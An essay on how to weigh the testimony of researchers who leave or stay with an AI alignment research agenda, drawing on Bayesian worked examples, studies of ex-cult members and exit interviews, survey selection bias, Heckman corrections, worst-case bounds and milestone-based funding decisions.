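Most researchers see only a small part of an agenda. Someone whose project went badly has learned something about the agenda, but also something about her supervisor, her choice of problem and her luck. How much of the disappointment she should attribute to the agenda depends on how much agendas differ from one another compared with projects inside the same agenda. If both kinds of difference follow bell curves, the right share is

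A² / (A² + P²/n)

where A is the standard deviation between agendas, P the standard deviation between projects within an agenda, and n the number of independent projects she has seen.

Suppose A is 5 points on some scale of success, P is 10, and a researcher's only project came out 15 points below what she had expected. She should attribute 25/(25 + 100), or a fifth, of the shortfall to the agenda, and so lower her opinion of it by 3 points. If four projects had come out 15 points low on average, the share would be a half and she should lower her opinion by 7.5 points. Four projects under the same supervisor would count for less, because a bad supervisor can spoil all four.

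A researcher who lowers her opinion by the full 15 points after one project is overgeneralising. Stayers can make the same mistake in the other direction after an early success, but outsiders who interview leavers will hear from an unusually high number of people with bad supervisors. Suppose half the supervisors on an agenda are good and half are bad, and that 10% of researchers leave under the good ones and 40% under the bad ones. Then 80% of leavers had a bad supervisor. Even if they all described their experience accurately, an outsider who believed them would get the wrong idea of what it is like to work on the agenda.

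Two people can have quite different experiences of the same supervisor, as Kwa and Gillen did at MIRI when they worked with Soares mostly in different months.

### Old knowledge and new interests

Leavers who stop reading about an agenda become less reliable judges of it, but not necessarily too pessimistic. Suppose someone gave up SAEs in early 2024 because they were bad at detecting things in conversations, and then stopped following the research. She would have missed the improvement that Google DeepMind got from fine-tuning them on chat data, so her reason would now be weaker than she thinks. But she would also have missed the tests of SAEs with partly random components, which might have made her more pessimistic.

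An interest in a new agenda has a more predictable effect. A leaver whose reputation and salary now depend on a rival method has reason to think it better than the old one. Hendrycks had a similar interest when he criticised mechanistic interpretability. This sort of interest is most likely to distort comparisons between the methods. It gives a researcher less reason to misreport an experiment she ran three years ago, particularly if former colleagues can contradict her.

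It is hard to find a leaver who is up to date on the agenda and has no stake in its failure. Those who keep up with it tend to have moved to a neighbouring agenda, and they have something to gain if the old one fails. Someone who left to teach mathematics has no such stake but probably hasn't read the recent papers. The DeepMind team is a partial exception, because it kept training and releasing SAEs after it stopped trying to improve them. That kept its knowledge current and gave it some reason to want SAEs to be useful.

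### The case for trusting leavers

Leavers know things that are not in the papers, such as which experiments a team ran but never wrote up, how long each attempt took, and what people said in private when it failed. Only someone involved in the 2022 project at MIRI could have reported how little time Soares spent with the team, and the project's failure is hard to interpret without that fact. Stayers know such things too, but they may have less reason to mention them.

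Many leavers also criticize an agenda they had put their own work into. Courts in the United States admit some second-hand statements on a similar principle, that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them.

Suppose a researcher whose career depends on an agenda will praise it 90% of the time if it is promising and 60% of the time if it is poor, and will otherwise criticise it. An outsider starts out 30% confident that the agenda is promising. The researcher's praise is 1.5 times as likely if the agenda is promising as if it is poor, so hearing it raises the outsider's confidence only to 39%. Her criticism is four times as likely if the agenda is poor, so hearing that instead lowers the outsider's confidence to about 10%.

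Now suppose she has taken a job on a rival agenda, and will criticise the old one 90% of the time if it is poor and 60% of the time if it is promising. The same criticism then lowers the outsider's confidence only to 22%. The weight of her criticism therefore depends on what she stood to gain when she made it. Doubts that a researcher expressed before she had anywhere else to go are stronger evidence than the same doubts in a farewell post. MIRI's admission in December 2019 that its concrete results were disappointing also deserves a good deal of weight, because MIRI made it while asking for donations.

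Leavers also have reputations to protect, and blaming the agenda makes them look better than blaming their own ability. So it is reassuring when they acknowledge that they may have been at fault. Soares listed poor implementation among the possible causes of MIRI's failure, and Tan blamed his own self-management and research taste. These admissions are hard to explain as excuses, though they don't make the rest of what Soares and Tan say true.

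### DiPaolo's reluctant convert

In a 2018 article, the philosopher Joshua DiPaolo considers whether converts make better advocates for a view than people who have always held it. His answer depends on whether the convert wanted to convert. The idea that converts make better advocates comes from *Alciphron*, a dialogue George Berkeley published in 1732.

A reluctant convert, unlike someone glad to be rid of the old view, wanted the new view to be false and resisted it before accepting it. C. S. Lewis, who as a young man found the idea of believing in God burdensome, described his conversion to Christianity this way. DiPaolo also gives the example of Michelle Alexander, who once thought it crazy to call American mass imprisonment a new Jim Crow and later became one of the best-known defenders of the comparison.

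Listeners can't easily dismiss a reluctant advocate by saying that she believes what she wanted to believe, or that she never understood the view she rejects. DiPaolo thinks reluctance can also help her reason well, because a person looking for a way to avoid a conclusion may be less gullible than one eager to accept it, and may consider more alternatives. He doesn't claim that she reasons better than an impartial inquirer who wants only the truth, since he imagines the two using much the same methods.

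DiPaolo also sees disadvantages in being a convert. Listeners may suspect a convert of dogmatic zeal, or think that someone who has changed her mind once will do so again. Advocates who never converted do better in some respects, and DiPaolo concludes that only empirical work can show how much conversion matters.

Much of this concerns who is persuasive rather than who is right. An outsider evaluating an agenda should care about a leaver's reluctance only to the extent that it makes her judgment better evidence. In the threshold model, a reluctant leaver has a low threshold, so an outsider should take her departure more seriously than that of someone who was looking for an excuse to leave. The same applies to departures that are difficult for other reasons.

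However, her own estimate is likely to be further from the truth. When the true chance is 20% and estimates have a spread of 10 points, the leavers with a threshold of 15% put it at 9% on average. Those with a threshold of 5% put it at about 0.6%, because only extremely bad luck would drive such a determined researcher out of a promising agenda. (The bell curve exaggerates this a little by allowing estimates below zero.) Her reluctance to leave rules out wishful thinking, but not unlucky experiments. The outsider should therefore give extra weight to the fact that she left, but little to her estimate.

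Wanting an agenda to succeed also doesn't help a researcher detect errors that everyone shares. However much Kantamneni and colleagues wanted SAEs to succeed, wanting this could not have helped them find a defect in the SAEs they tested. Repeating the experiments with another group's SAEs was a much better safeguard, and someone who didn't care whether SAEs succeeded could have done it equally well.

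It is also hard to tell which leavers were reluctant. Critics have a reason to exaggerate how firmly they once believed, because a former believer's criticism is more persuasive. What they published at the time is a better guide. Soares passes this test because his hopes for the 2017 programme were on record two years before he gave it up. Tan is harder to classify because he had once believed in SAEs but no longer enjoyed the work by the time he left.

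In a later article, *Conversion, Causes, and Closed-Mindedness*, DiPaolo (2020) describes how conversion might worsen someone's judgment. He discusses the complaint that people believe only what they grew up believing. Many converts can reply that they believe the opposite, but he argues that if the real worry is closed-mindedness, conversion may add to it. Psychologists have documented moral self-licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly. A convert may similarly feel that she has already proved her open-mindedness and needn't listen any more.

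DiPaolo offers this as a possibility, and it may not be common among researchers. An interviewer could check for it by asking leavers what result would bring them back to the agenda. A leaver who can't think of one may have a proof that the agenda is impossible, but has more likely stopped thinking about it. Neither Tan nor the DeepMind team ruled out coming back.

De Cruz, in *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement*, is more cautious about how much a conversion shows. She imagines two atheist philosophers, Miguel and Catherine, who know the same arguments about God. Miguel considers Catherine as good a judge of these arguments as he is. If she later became a Christian, the conversion could also have changed how she weighs the arguments, so he could no longer assume that they are equally good judges. He would have to look at her reasons to decide whether her conversion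 is evidence for Christianity.

A change of research agenda is usually less drastic. A researcher who moves from SAEs to linear probes can still agree with her old colleagues about what an experiment found, but her idea of progress may change. If she used to value understanding for its own sake and now values only performance on practical tasks, she will think less of her old agenda without having learned anything new about it.

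### Former members of new religious movements

Scholars of religion have argued about leavers' testimony for decades. Former members of new religious movements, which newspapers usually called cults, often gave alarming accounts of the groups they had left. Bryan Wilson, a sociologist at Oxford, thought neither researchers nor courts could readily regard these former members as reliable witnesses. He suspected they wanted to vindicate themselves by presenting themselves as victims who had become crusaders.

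Some evidence supported Wilson. Trudy Solomon argued in 1981 that former members' opinions depended heavily on whom they had met since leaving, particularly anti-cult campaigners. James R. Lewis reached the same conclusion in 1986 after surveying 154 former members of controversial groups. In *Member versus Ex-member Profiles*, he recalls finding a high correlation between stereotypical hostility to a group and exposure to the anti-cult movement. He later gathered more limited data from former members of two other groups, who were generally positive.

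How people left a group also seemed to affect how they judged it. Some families hired "deprogrammers" to argue members out of their beliefs, sometimes while holding them against their will. *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, a 1983 study of 66 people who had left Sun Myung Moon's church, found that most were still notably loyal to the group and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed had more negative views and had themselves coerced other members to leave. About a third reported serious emotional problems after leaving, but after an average of 3.8 years they seemed to have settled down.

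Stuart Wright interviewed 45 former members of three groups, all of whom had left voluntarily. About two thirds said they felt wiser for the experience, and fewer than one in ten thought they had been duped or brainwashed. But he found them through posters, newspaper advertisements and personal contacts, so we don't know how well they represented others who left voluntarily.

Critics of Solomon pointed out that the causation behind her correlation could run the other way, since former members who already disliked their group would be more likely to seek out campaigners against it. Suppose 100 people leave, 50 of them hostile and 50 friendly, and that 60% of the hostile ones and 10% of the friendly ones contact campaigners. Then 30 of the 35 who make contact are hostile (86%), compared with 20 of the other 65 (31%). A survey would find a strong link between contact and hostility even though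 no campaigner had changed anyone's mind.

Comparing deprogrammed people with voluntary leavers avoids part of this problem, because relatives, rather than the members themselves, chose the deprogramming. But relatives may have been quicker to intervene in the worst cases, and a survey of former members leaves out anyone who found deprogramming unconvincing and returned to the group. These two selection effects could explain some of the deprogrammed members' negativity.

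The psychologist Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi thought scholars like Wilson had been badly wrong. He argued that when new religious movements ended in catastrophe, the allegations of hostile outsiders and former members had turned out closer to the truth than the accounts of sympathetic academics. The 1978 deaths at Jonestown and the 1995 nerve gas attack by the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo are among the best-known examples.

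This is a strong argument against ignoring former members but a weaker one for believing them in general, because Beit-Hallahmi started from groups that had ended in disaster. If former members made similar allegations about a hundred groups and three ended in catastrophe, they would have been right about those three and might still have been wrong about most of the hundred. Wilson's suspicion, in turn, doesn't show that former members are wrong, because one can be eager to vindicate herself and still be right about what the leader did with the money. Her motives matter less than whether someone can check the allegation.

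The parallel with research agendas is limited. Nobody deprograms alignment researchers, they rarely lose their families by leaving an agenda, and other people can often repeat their experiments. But leavers do join new teams, which may already have a standard account of what is wrong with the old approach. A leaver who picks up that account from her new colleagues is repeating one opinion that outsiders have probably heard, so it is useful to check which of her criticisms she made before she moved.

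Some researchers, such as Tan and the DeepMind team, still saw value in what they had given up, like the former members who stayed loyal. An outsider who expects every leaver to be bitter will misread them.

### What people say when they leave and what they say later

Many companies interview employees who resign, and a few researchers have checked whether those employees give the same answers later. In a widely cited 1985 study, Zarandona and Camuso compared the reasons people gave when they left with the reasons they gave 18 months later.

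| Reason for leaving | On leaving | 18 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | 38% | 12% |
| Supervision | 4% | 24% |

The usual explanation is that people who are leaving want a good reference, so they blame the pay and keep quiet about the boss. Eighteen months later they have less to lose. If so, the second set of answers is closer to the truth, and anyone who relied on the first would have missed most of the complaints about supervision. But the later answers may also have become less accurate with time, because people may have forgotten how much the salary mattered or decided after arguing with friends that the boss was to blame. The figures show that stated reasons change, but we can't tell from them which reasons were true.

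Alignment researchers who leave an agenda probably have at least as much reason to be polite as employees who leave a job. A former supervisor may review their next paper or advise their next funder. When a researcher's only stated reason for leaving is "I found something more exciting", outsiders should be a little suspicious, as they would be of an employee who says only "I found something better paid". Researchers who leave an agenda also often stay in the same small field, so they may still have something to lose by being candid 18 months later.

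Interviewing a leaver when she leaves and again later would be more useful than either interview alone. A reason she gives both times is less likely to come from politeness or hindsight. If she mentions a bad supervisor only in the second interview, the interviewer can ask whether she complained to anyone at the time.

### What leavers are in a position to know

The causes of bias affect some claims much more than others.

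| What the leaver claims | What she bases it on | What could mislead her | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| We tried this | Taking part | Faulty memory | Notes, code and colleagues |
| This is what stopped us | Watching it fail | Protecting her reputation, or blaming one cause among several | Ask a stayer, or try again without the obstacle |
| Something else is better | Experience of both, if she has worked on both | Her new job, and an old method that has since improved | Compare the current methods on the same task |
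| Nobody could make it work | Her own attempt and those she has heard about | Everything above, plus bad luck | Usually impossible, unless she has a general argument |

A leaver can report what her team tried about as reliably as anyone, and outsiders can use this information whatever they think of her motives. Her explanation of what went wrong deserves nearly as much attention if it is specific. Others can test a claim like "The reconstructions lost information that mattered for unfamiliar requests", whereas "The approach was confused" mostly expresses how she feels about the approach.

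Working on the agenda gives a leaver little knowledge of whether anyone could succeed, because that depends on attempts nobody has made yet. In the earlier MIRI example, one team's failure lowered an outsider's confidence in the theory only from 30% to 26%. On the same assumptions, ten independent failures would lower it to about 4%, but few alignment agendas have had ten independent teams.

A leaver may have better evidence than a record of failure, such as a proof that no method of a certain kind can work. Other researchers can check the proof, and it would be just as good if she had never worked on the agenda.

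## Combining the testimony of those who stay and those who leave

An outsider who asks around will mostly find current researchers and the few leavers who have written about their reasons. A better method is to choose a past date, list everyone who was working mainly on the agenda then, and try to reach all of them. Elton and colleagues did this with mutual funds, following every fund that existed at the end of 1976.

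### Starting from a fixed date

Suppose 20 people were working on an agenda in January 2023. By January 2026, eight of them have left and ten new people have joined. A survey of current researchers would reach 22 people but none of the eight who left. A survey of the 2023 cohort would reach both the 12 who stayed and the eight who left. It would miss the newcomers, who have had less time to be disappointed, so an organiser who wants their views would have to ask them separately.

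A survey of current researchers can miss many people who have left. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) used publication records to follow 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who began publishing in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten, so a survey of those still publishing in 2010 would have missed about half of them. Publication records don't show why anyone stopped, so they can't distinguish a scientist who moved to a company that publishes nothing from one who gave up research.

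In alignment, a list made from papers would also leave out many of the people who matter most. MIRI published little of its 2017 programme, and someone who spent six months on SAEs without results may have no papers. Such people are probably more likely than others to have left, so the list would bring back the bias the organiser is trying to remove. Payrolls, grant records and participant lists from training programmes are better sources, and a funder may already have some of them.

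*Devaluation underlies gendered US faculty departures across disciplines and institutions* describes a large survey that used employment records in this way. In 2021 the researchers set out to survey all current and former tenured and tenure-track faculty in 29 fields at the 391 American institutions that grant PhDs. They identified former faculty as people who appeared in earlier years' records but no longer worked at any of these institutions. Some of these people had retired or moved to other colleges, so the researchers still had to separate them from those who had left academia.

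AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, recruited people differently for its 2024 survey of the field. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that virtually all of the roughly 125 respondents came from posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. It did not start from a list of people to invite, so nobody can tell how many ignored the invitation or never saw it because they had left the field and stopped reading the forum. Only about 40% of the respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, so most had little time to take up an agenda and abandon it.

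The respondents were most excited about interpretability and evaluating models, and less excited about theory. Berg and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects the opinions of an "idiosyncratic set of current alignment researchers" and doesn't mean that people should stop doing theory. They have an interest in saying so, because they like neglected approaches and expect most of them to count as theory, but the warning is sound. Some respondents may well have switched agendas, but a reader would need to know who had left which agenda before using their answers to judge one.

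People who give career advice to scientists make a similar mistake. *Beware survivorship bias in advice on science careers* (Hemprich-Bennett, Rabaiotti and Kennedy, 2021), a column in *Nature*, urges readers to talk to people who left science as well as those who stayed. Kennedy had left English literature because she couldn't afford to live on the insecure teaching jobs available. The column adds that setbacks might seem good for a career in a study of current scientists, because the study would leave out everyone whose career was ended by them.

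Even with a complete list, some people won't reply. *Reasons for faculty departures from an academic medical center* compares 85 former faculty members of a medical school who answered a survey with those who did not. Men made up 68% of those who answered and 72% of those who did not. The two groups were similar in gender, but the people who did not answer could still have had quite different reasons for leaving.

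### Heckman's correction

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a method for estimating the average of a whole group from the part of it that researchers can observe. He developed it for problems such as wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) explain the method in *Is the Magic Still There?*. A researcher first estimates how likely each person was to end up in the observed group, here the stayers, from characteristics such as seniority or source of funding. She then uses that probability to estimate how much selection has distorted the answers, and corrects for it. The correction uses the inverse Mills ratio, φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α)), which is the same fraction that raises the stayers' average in the threshold model.

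To do this reliably, she needs something that affects whether people leave but is unrelated to the agenda's promise, which statisticians call an exclusion restriction. A funder closing because its founder went bankrupt could serve this purpose. Its researchers would need new grants to continue, and only the more hopeful would look for them. A visa that ties people to one employer would have the opposite effect, because its holders would stay despite doubts that would make others leave.

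Suppose the bankrupt founder had been paying half the researchers on an agenda. Of the other half, 69% stay and put the chance of success at 25.1% on average. Of those who lost their grants, only 31% stay, with an average estimate of 31.4%. If estimates follow a bell curve, these shares correspond to inverse Mills ratios of 0.509 and 1.141. Write θ for the average estimate of the whole group before anyone left, and σ for the spread of the estimates:

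θ + 0.509σ = 25.1

θ + 1.141σ = 31.4

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a σ of about 10 points, which makes θ, the average of the whole group, about 20%. The researcher has found this average without interviewing anyone who left.

This method doesn't work with a dozen people, because one person's decision can more than halve the answer. Suppose six researchers have each kind of funding, and four of the first group and two of the second stay. With the same average estimates, θ is 19%. If three of the first group had stayed instead of four, θ would be 8%.

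Suitable events are also rare. Among a dozen researchers, perhaps none has a restrictive visa or a funder that has closed. If a funder does close, it may have done so because it lost faith in the agenda, in which case the closure is related to the agenda's promise. Larger fields have the same problem. Bushway and colleagues reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of Heckman's method and found potentially valid exclusion restrictions in only four.

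Statistical software will produce a corrected estimate even without a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. It then relies entirely on the exact shape of the bell curve to separate the effect of selection from the effects of the other variables. The two are often so closely correlated that the estimate is very imprecise, and Bushway and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figure, though biased, may be closer to the truth. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, recommends checking for this correlation before choosing a method.

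Another option is to assume several strengths for the correlation between optimism and staying, and see how much the answer changes. *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (Cook, Lee and Newberger, 2021) provides software for this. Suppose 69% of a group stay, their estimates average 25%, and the whole group's estimates have a spread of 10 points. The whole group's average would be 25% if the correlation were 0, 22.5% if it were 0.5, and 20% if it were 1.

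### Bounds

An organiser who can't estimate the missing answers can still calculate how much they could matter. Suppose she contacts all 20 people in the cohort. The 12 stayers put the chance of success at 25% on average, and three leavers put it at 10%. The other five leavers don't reply. A probability can't be lower than 0% or higher than 100%, so the average for all 20 must be at least

(12 × 25 + 3 × 10 + 5 × 0) / 20 = 16.5%

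and at most

(12 × 25 + 3 × 10 + 5 × 100) / 20 = 41.5%

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification (2020)* calls such limits worst-case bounds because they need no assumptions about the missing answers and so are as wide as the data allow. The distance between them is the share of people who are silent times the range of possible answers, here a quarter of 100, or 25 points.

The upper limit requires five people who gave up an agenda to be certain it will succeed, which is hard to believe. The organiser can narrow the range by making an assumption about the silent five.

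| Assumption about the silent five | Average for all 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% to 41.5% |
| On average, no more hopeful than the average stayer | 16.5% to 22.75% |
| On average, the same as the three leavers who replied | 19% |

Under the second assumption, the stayers' 25% lies outside the range, so anyone who interviewed only stayers would overestimate the cohort's average. For the cohort to average 25%, the silent five would have to average 34%. That could happen if they had left for family reasons, or if the most hopeful leavers had joined a secretive company to continue similar work. The second assumption is more plausible when most people leave because of doubts.

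In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues for reporting results as ranges. He thinks readers can widely agree on conclusions that need only weak assumptions, whereas exact figures often rest on strong assumptions that others reject. He criticizes "dueling certitudes", in which researchers make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. Two outsiders would do this if one interviewed stayers and announced 25% while the other interviewed leavers and announced 10%.

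Worst-case bounds can be too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used them in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. If 15 of the 20 people were silent, the range would be 75 percentage points wide, and the organiser would learn almost nothing.

Getting more answers is a better way to narrow the range than adding assumptions. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, recommend choosing some of the silent people at random and trying much harder to reach them. Because they were chosen at random, their answers can represent those of the rest. With only five silent people, the organiser might as well try to reach all of them, and each new answer would narrow the range by five points.

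Coppock and colleagues assume that people would give the same answer whenever and however someone asked. Leavers might not, since employees who resign can give different reasons 18 months later. The organiser should therefore follow up soon and ask the same questions.

Bounds also describe only what the cohort believes, so they don't correct for entry selection.

### What to ask

Asking whether an agenda is promising will produce answers that mix up the five judgments a leaver might hold. Agreement scales don't help much. Berg and colleagues used a five-point scale to ask how far people agreed with statements such as that alignment research is on track to solve alignment. Two people who both "somewhat agree" might have 55% and 85% in mind, and nothing that happens later will prove either of them wrong. Asking for the probability of a definite result by a definite date, as in expert elicitation,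 avoids both problems.

For SAEs, the result might be that an SAE-based method finds a hidden goal in a model after simpler methods have failed, in a test run by an outside team. The organiser could then ask:

| Judgment | Question |
|---|---|
| It cannot work | If a capable team had unlimited time, what is the probability that it would achieve this result? |
| It cannot work in time | What is the probability that any team will achieve it by 31 December 2029? What is the probability that AI able to do most intellectual work will exist before then? |
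| It did not work for us | If your team had two more years with the same people and money, what is the probability that it would achieve the result? What should another team do differently? |
| Something else is better | A funder can support one capable newcomer for two years. Which agenda should she work on, and why? |
| It does not suit me | If the pay, the location, your colleagues and the daily work had been ideal, would you still be working on this? |

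Stayers should answer the same questions as leavers, with small changes of wording. Suppose a stayer and a leaver both answer 60% to the first question, but for 2029 the stayer says 30% and the leaver says 5%. They agree that the method can work but disagree about how fast. An organiser who asked only for an overall opinion could easily miss this.

Everyone should also say what result, by what date, would make them double or halve their estimate. If a stayer and a leaver name the same experiment, somebody can run it. The organiser should then ask each person what their estimate was on the date that defines the cohort, and whether they wrote it down at the time. An estimate written down in 2023 deserves more weight than one recalled later.

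Once the dates have passed, the organiser can score the answers. A common method is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Lower scores are better. If the result doesn't arrive, a stayer who said 25% scores 0.0625 and a leaver who said 10% scores 0.01. If it does arrive, they score 0.5625 and 0.81. One question can't show who is the better judge, because even if 25% is the right probability, the result usually won't arrive and the leaver will score better. The organiser therefore needs many questions, with dates close enough to be useful.

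### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before they know the results, researchers can also state what would make them give up. In January, an SAE team might choose 20 unfamiliar datasets and write down that half its members will move to other work unless its detectors beat the best linear probe on at least five of them by December. Each member would also record a probability that the team will meet this target. Nobody could then lower the target after a bad year, and members would have made their estimates before anyone had a departure to justify.

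A criterion like this also makes staying more informative. Suppose a promising agenda has a 20% chance of missing its target and a poor one has a 70% chance. An outsider who is initially 30% confident that the agenda is promising should become about 11% confident if the team misses the target and about 53% confident if the team meets it. In the earlier example, which had the same starting point, learning only that one researcher had stayed for another year raised the outsider's confidence to just 34%.

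ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research, works partly this way. Prysmian's company magazine *INSIGHT ISSUE 2* (2022) quotes an instruction from Congress to set milestones and to "terminate or restructure projects" that don't meet them. Managers still have a good deal of discretion. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, they can quickly end a project that isn't progressing.

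*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study how its staff managed projects. Staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects they shortened or gave less money were less likely to produce research output in the short term than other projects that ended up the same size. This suggests that staff tended to cut the weaker projects, though the cuts may also have disrupted the work.

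A team hoping to become less confused about what an agent is would find it much harder to write a milestone than an energy project, which can aim for a cheaper battery. The team might choose a milestone it could hardly fail to meet. A strict deadline would also end some slow projects that would eventually have succeeded.

Milestones can't cover every good reason to stop, either. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, runs an alignment programme called Safeguarded AI. In a call for proposals that closed on 1 October 2025, ARIA (2025) planned a second phase for one part of the programme, from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, with the chosen team reporting along the way. On 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and that the agency would improve the programme's own tools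 instead of paying for specialised AI systems to use them. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists the abandoned part as cancelled.

The second phase hadn't begun, so no team had missed a milestone in it. ARIA also said that it still believed in the programme's vision as much as before, so an outsider should read the cancellation as a sign that something else is better and lower their opinion of the original idea only slightly. A funder could prepare for such cases by adding a criterion based on outside developments, such as that it will stop paying for a specialised system once general-purpose models can do the same task.

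### Small groups and identifiable people

Twenty people are enough for the bounds, which describe those 20 rather than a larger population. If 15 answer, only five people's views are unknown. Small numbers become a problem when an organiser wants to compare subgroups or predict what will happen on another agenda. *Career Trajectories of Women From Underrepresented Minority Groups* followed 134 women assistant professors at one medical centre for three years. Of the 21 who left, 20 answered a survey about their new jobs, but that was too few to reveal any racial differences in where people went.

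Protecting people's identities is harder. If the organiser publishes the three leavers' average of 10%, and two of them tell each other they said 5% and 10%, they can work out that the third said 15%. Berg and colleagues released their raw data without names, which is reasonable with about 125 people from many organisations. But in a cohort of 20, a job title and a starting date would identify almost anyone.

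The organiser could publish only the range for the whole cohort. A reader would then need to know the other 14 answers to work out any one person's. But publishing only the range would also hide the disagreement between stayers and leavers, which readers would most like to see. As a compromise, someone outside the field could conduct the interviews, publish the range, and print individual comments only with permission. Some leavers under confidentiality agreements may also be able to give a probability, which is all the bounds require, even if they can't explain it.

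### Reading the evidence instead

An outsider doesn't need testimony from either group when the technical evidence is public, they can evaluate it, and it answers their question. For example, a developer choosing a detector for harmful requests can test SAEs and linear probes on her own data, so it shouldn't matter to her who has left the SAE agenda or why.

A student deciding whether to spend three years on SAEs needs to know whether anyone is likely to fix them, and how many attempted fixes failed and were never written up. Former members of the teams that tried could tell her this, whereas the published comparisons show how well current SAEs perform. For MIRI's 2017 programme, there is very little technical evidence to read.

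A funder who can't follow the mathematics has to rely on somebody else's judgment. She could pay an expert to read the papers, but most people qualified to do it will be researchers who stayed with the agenda.
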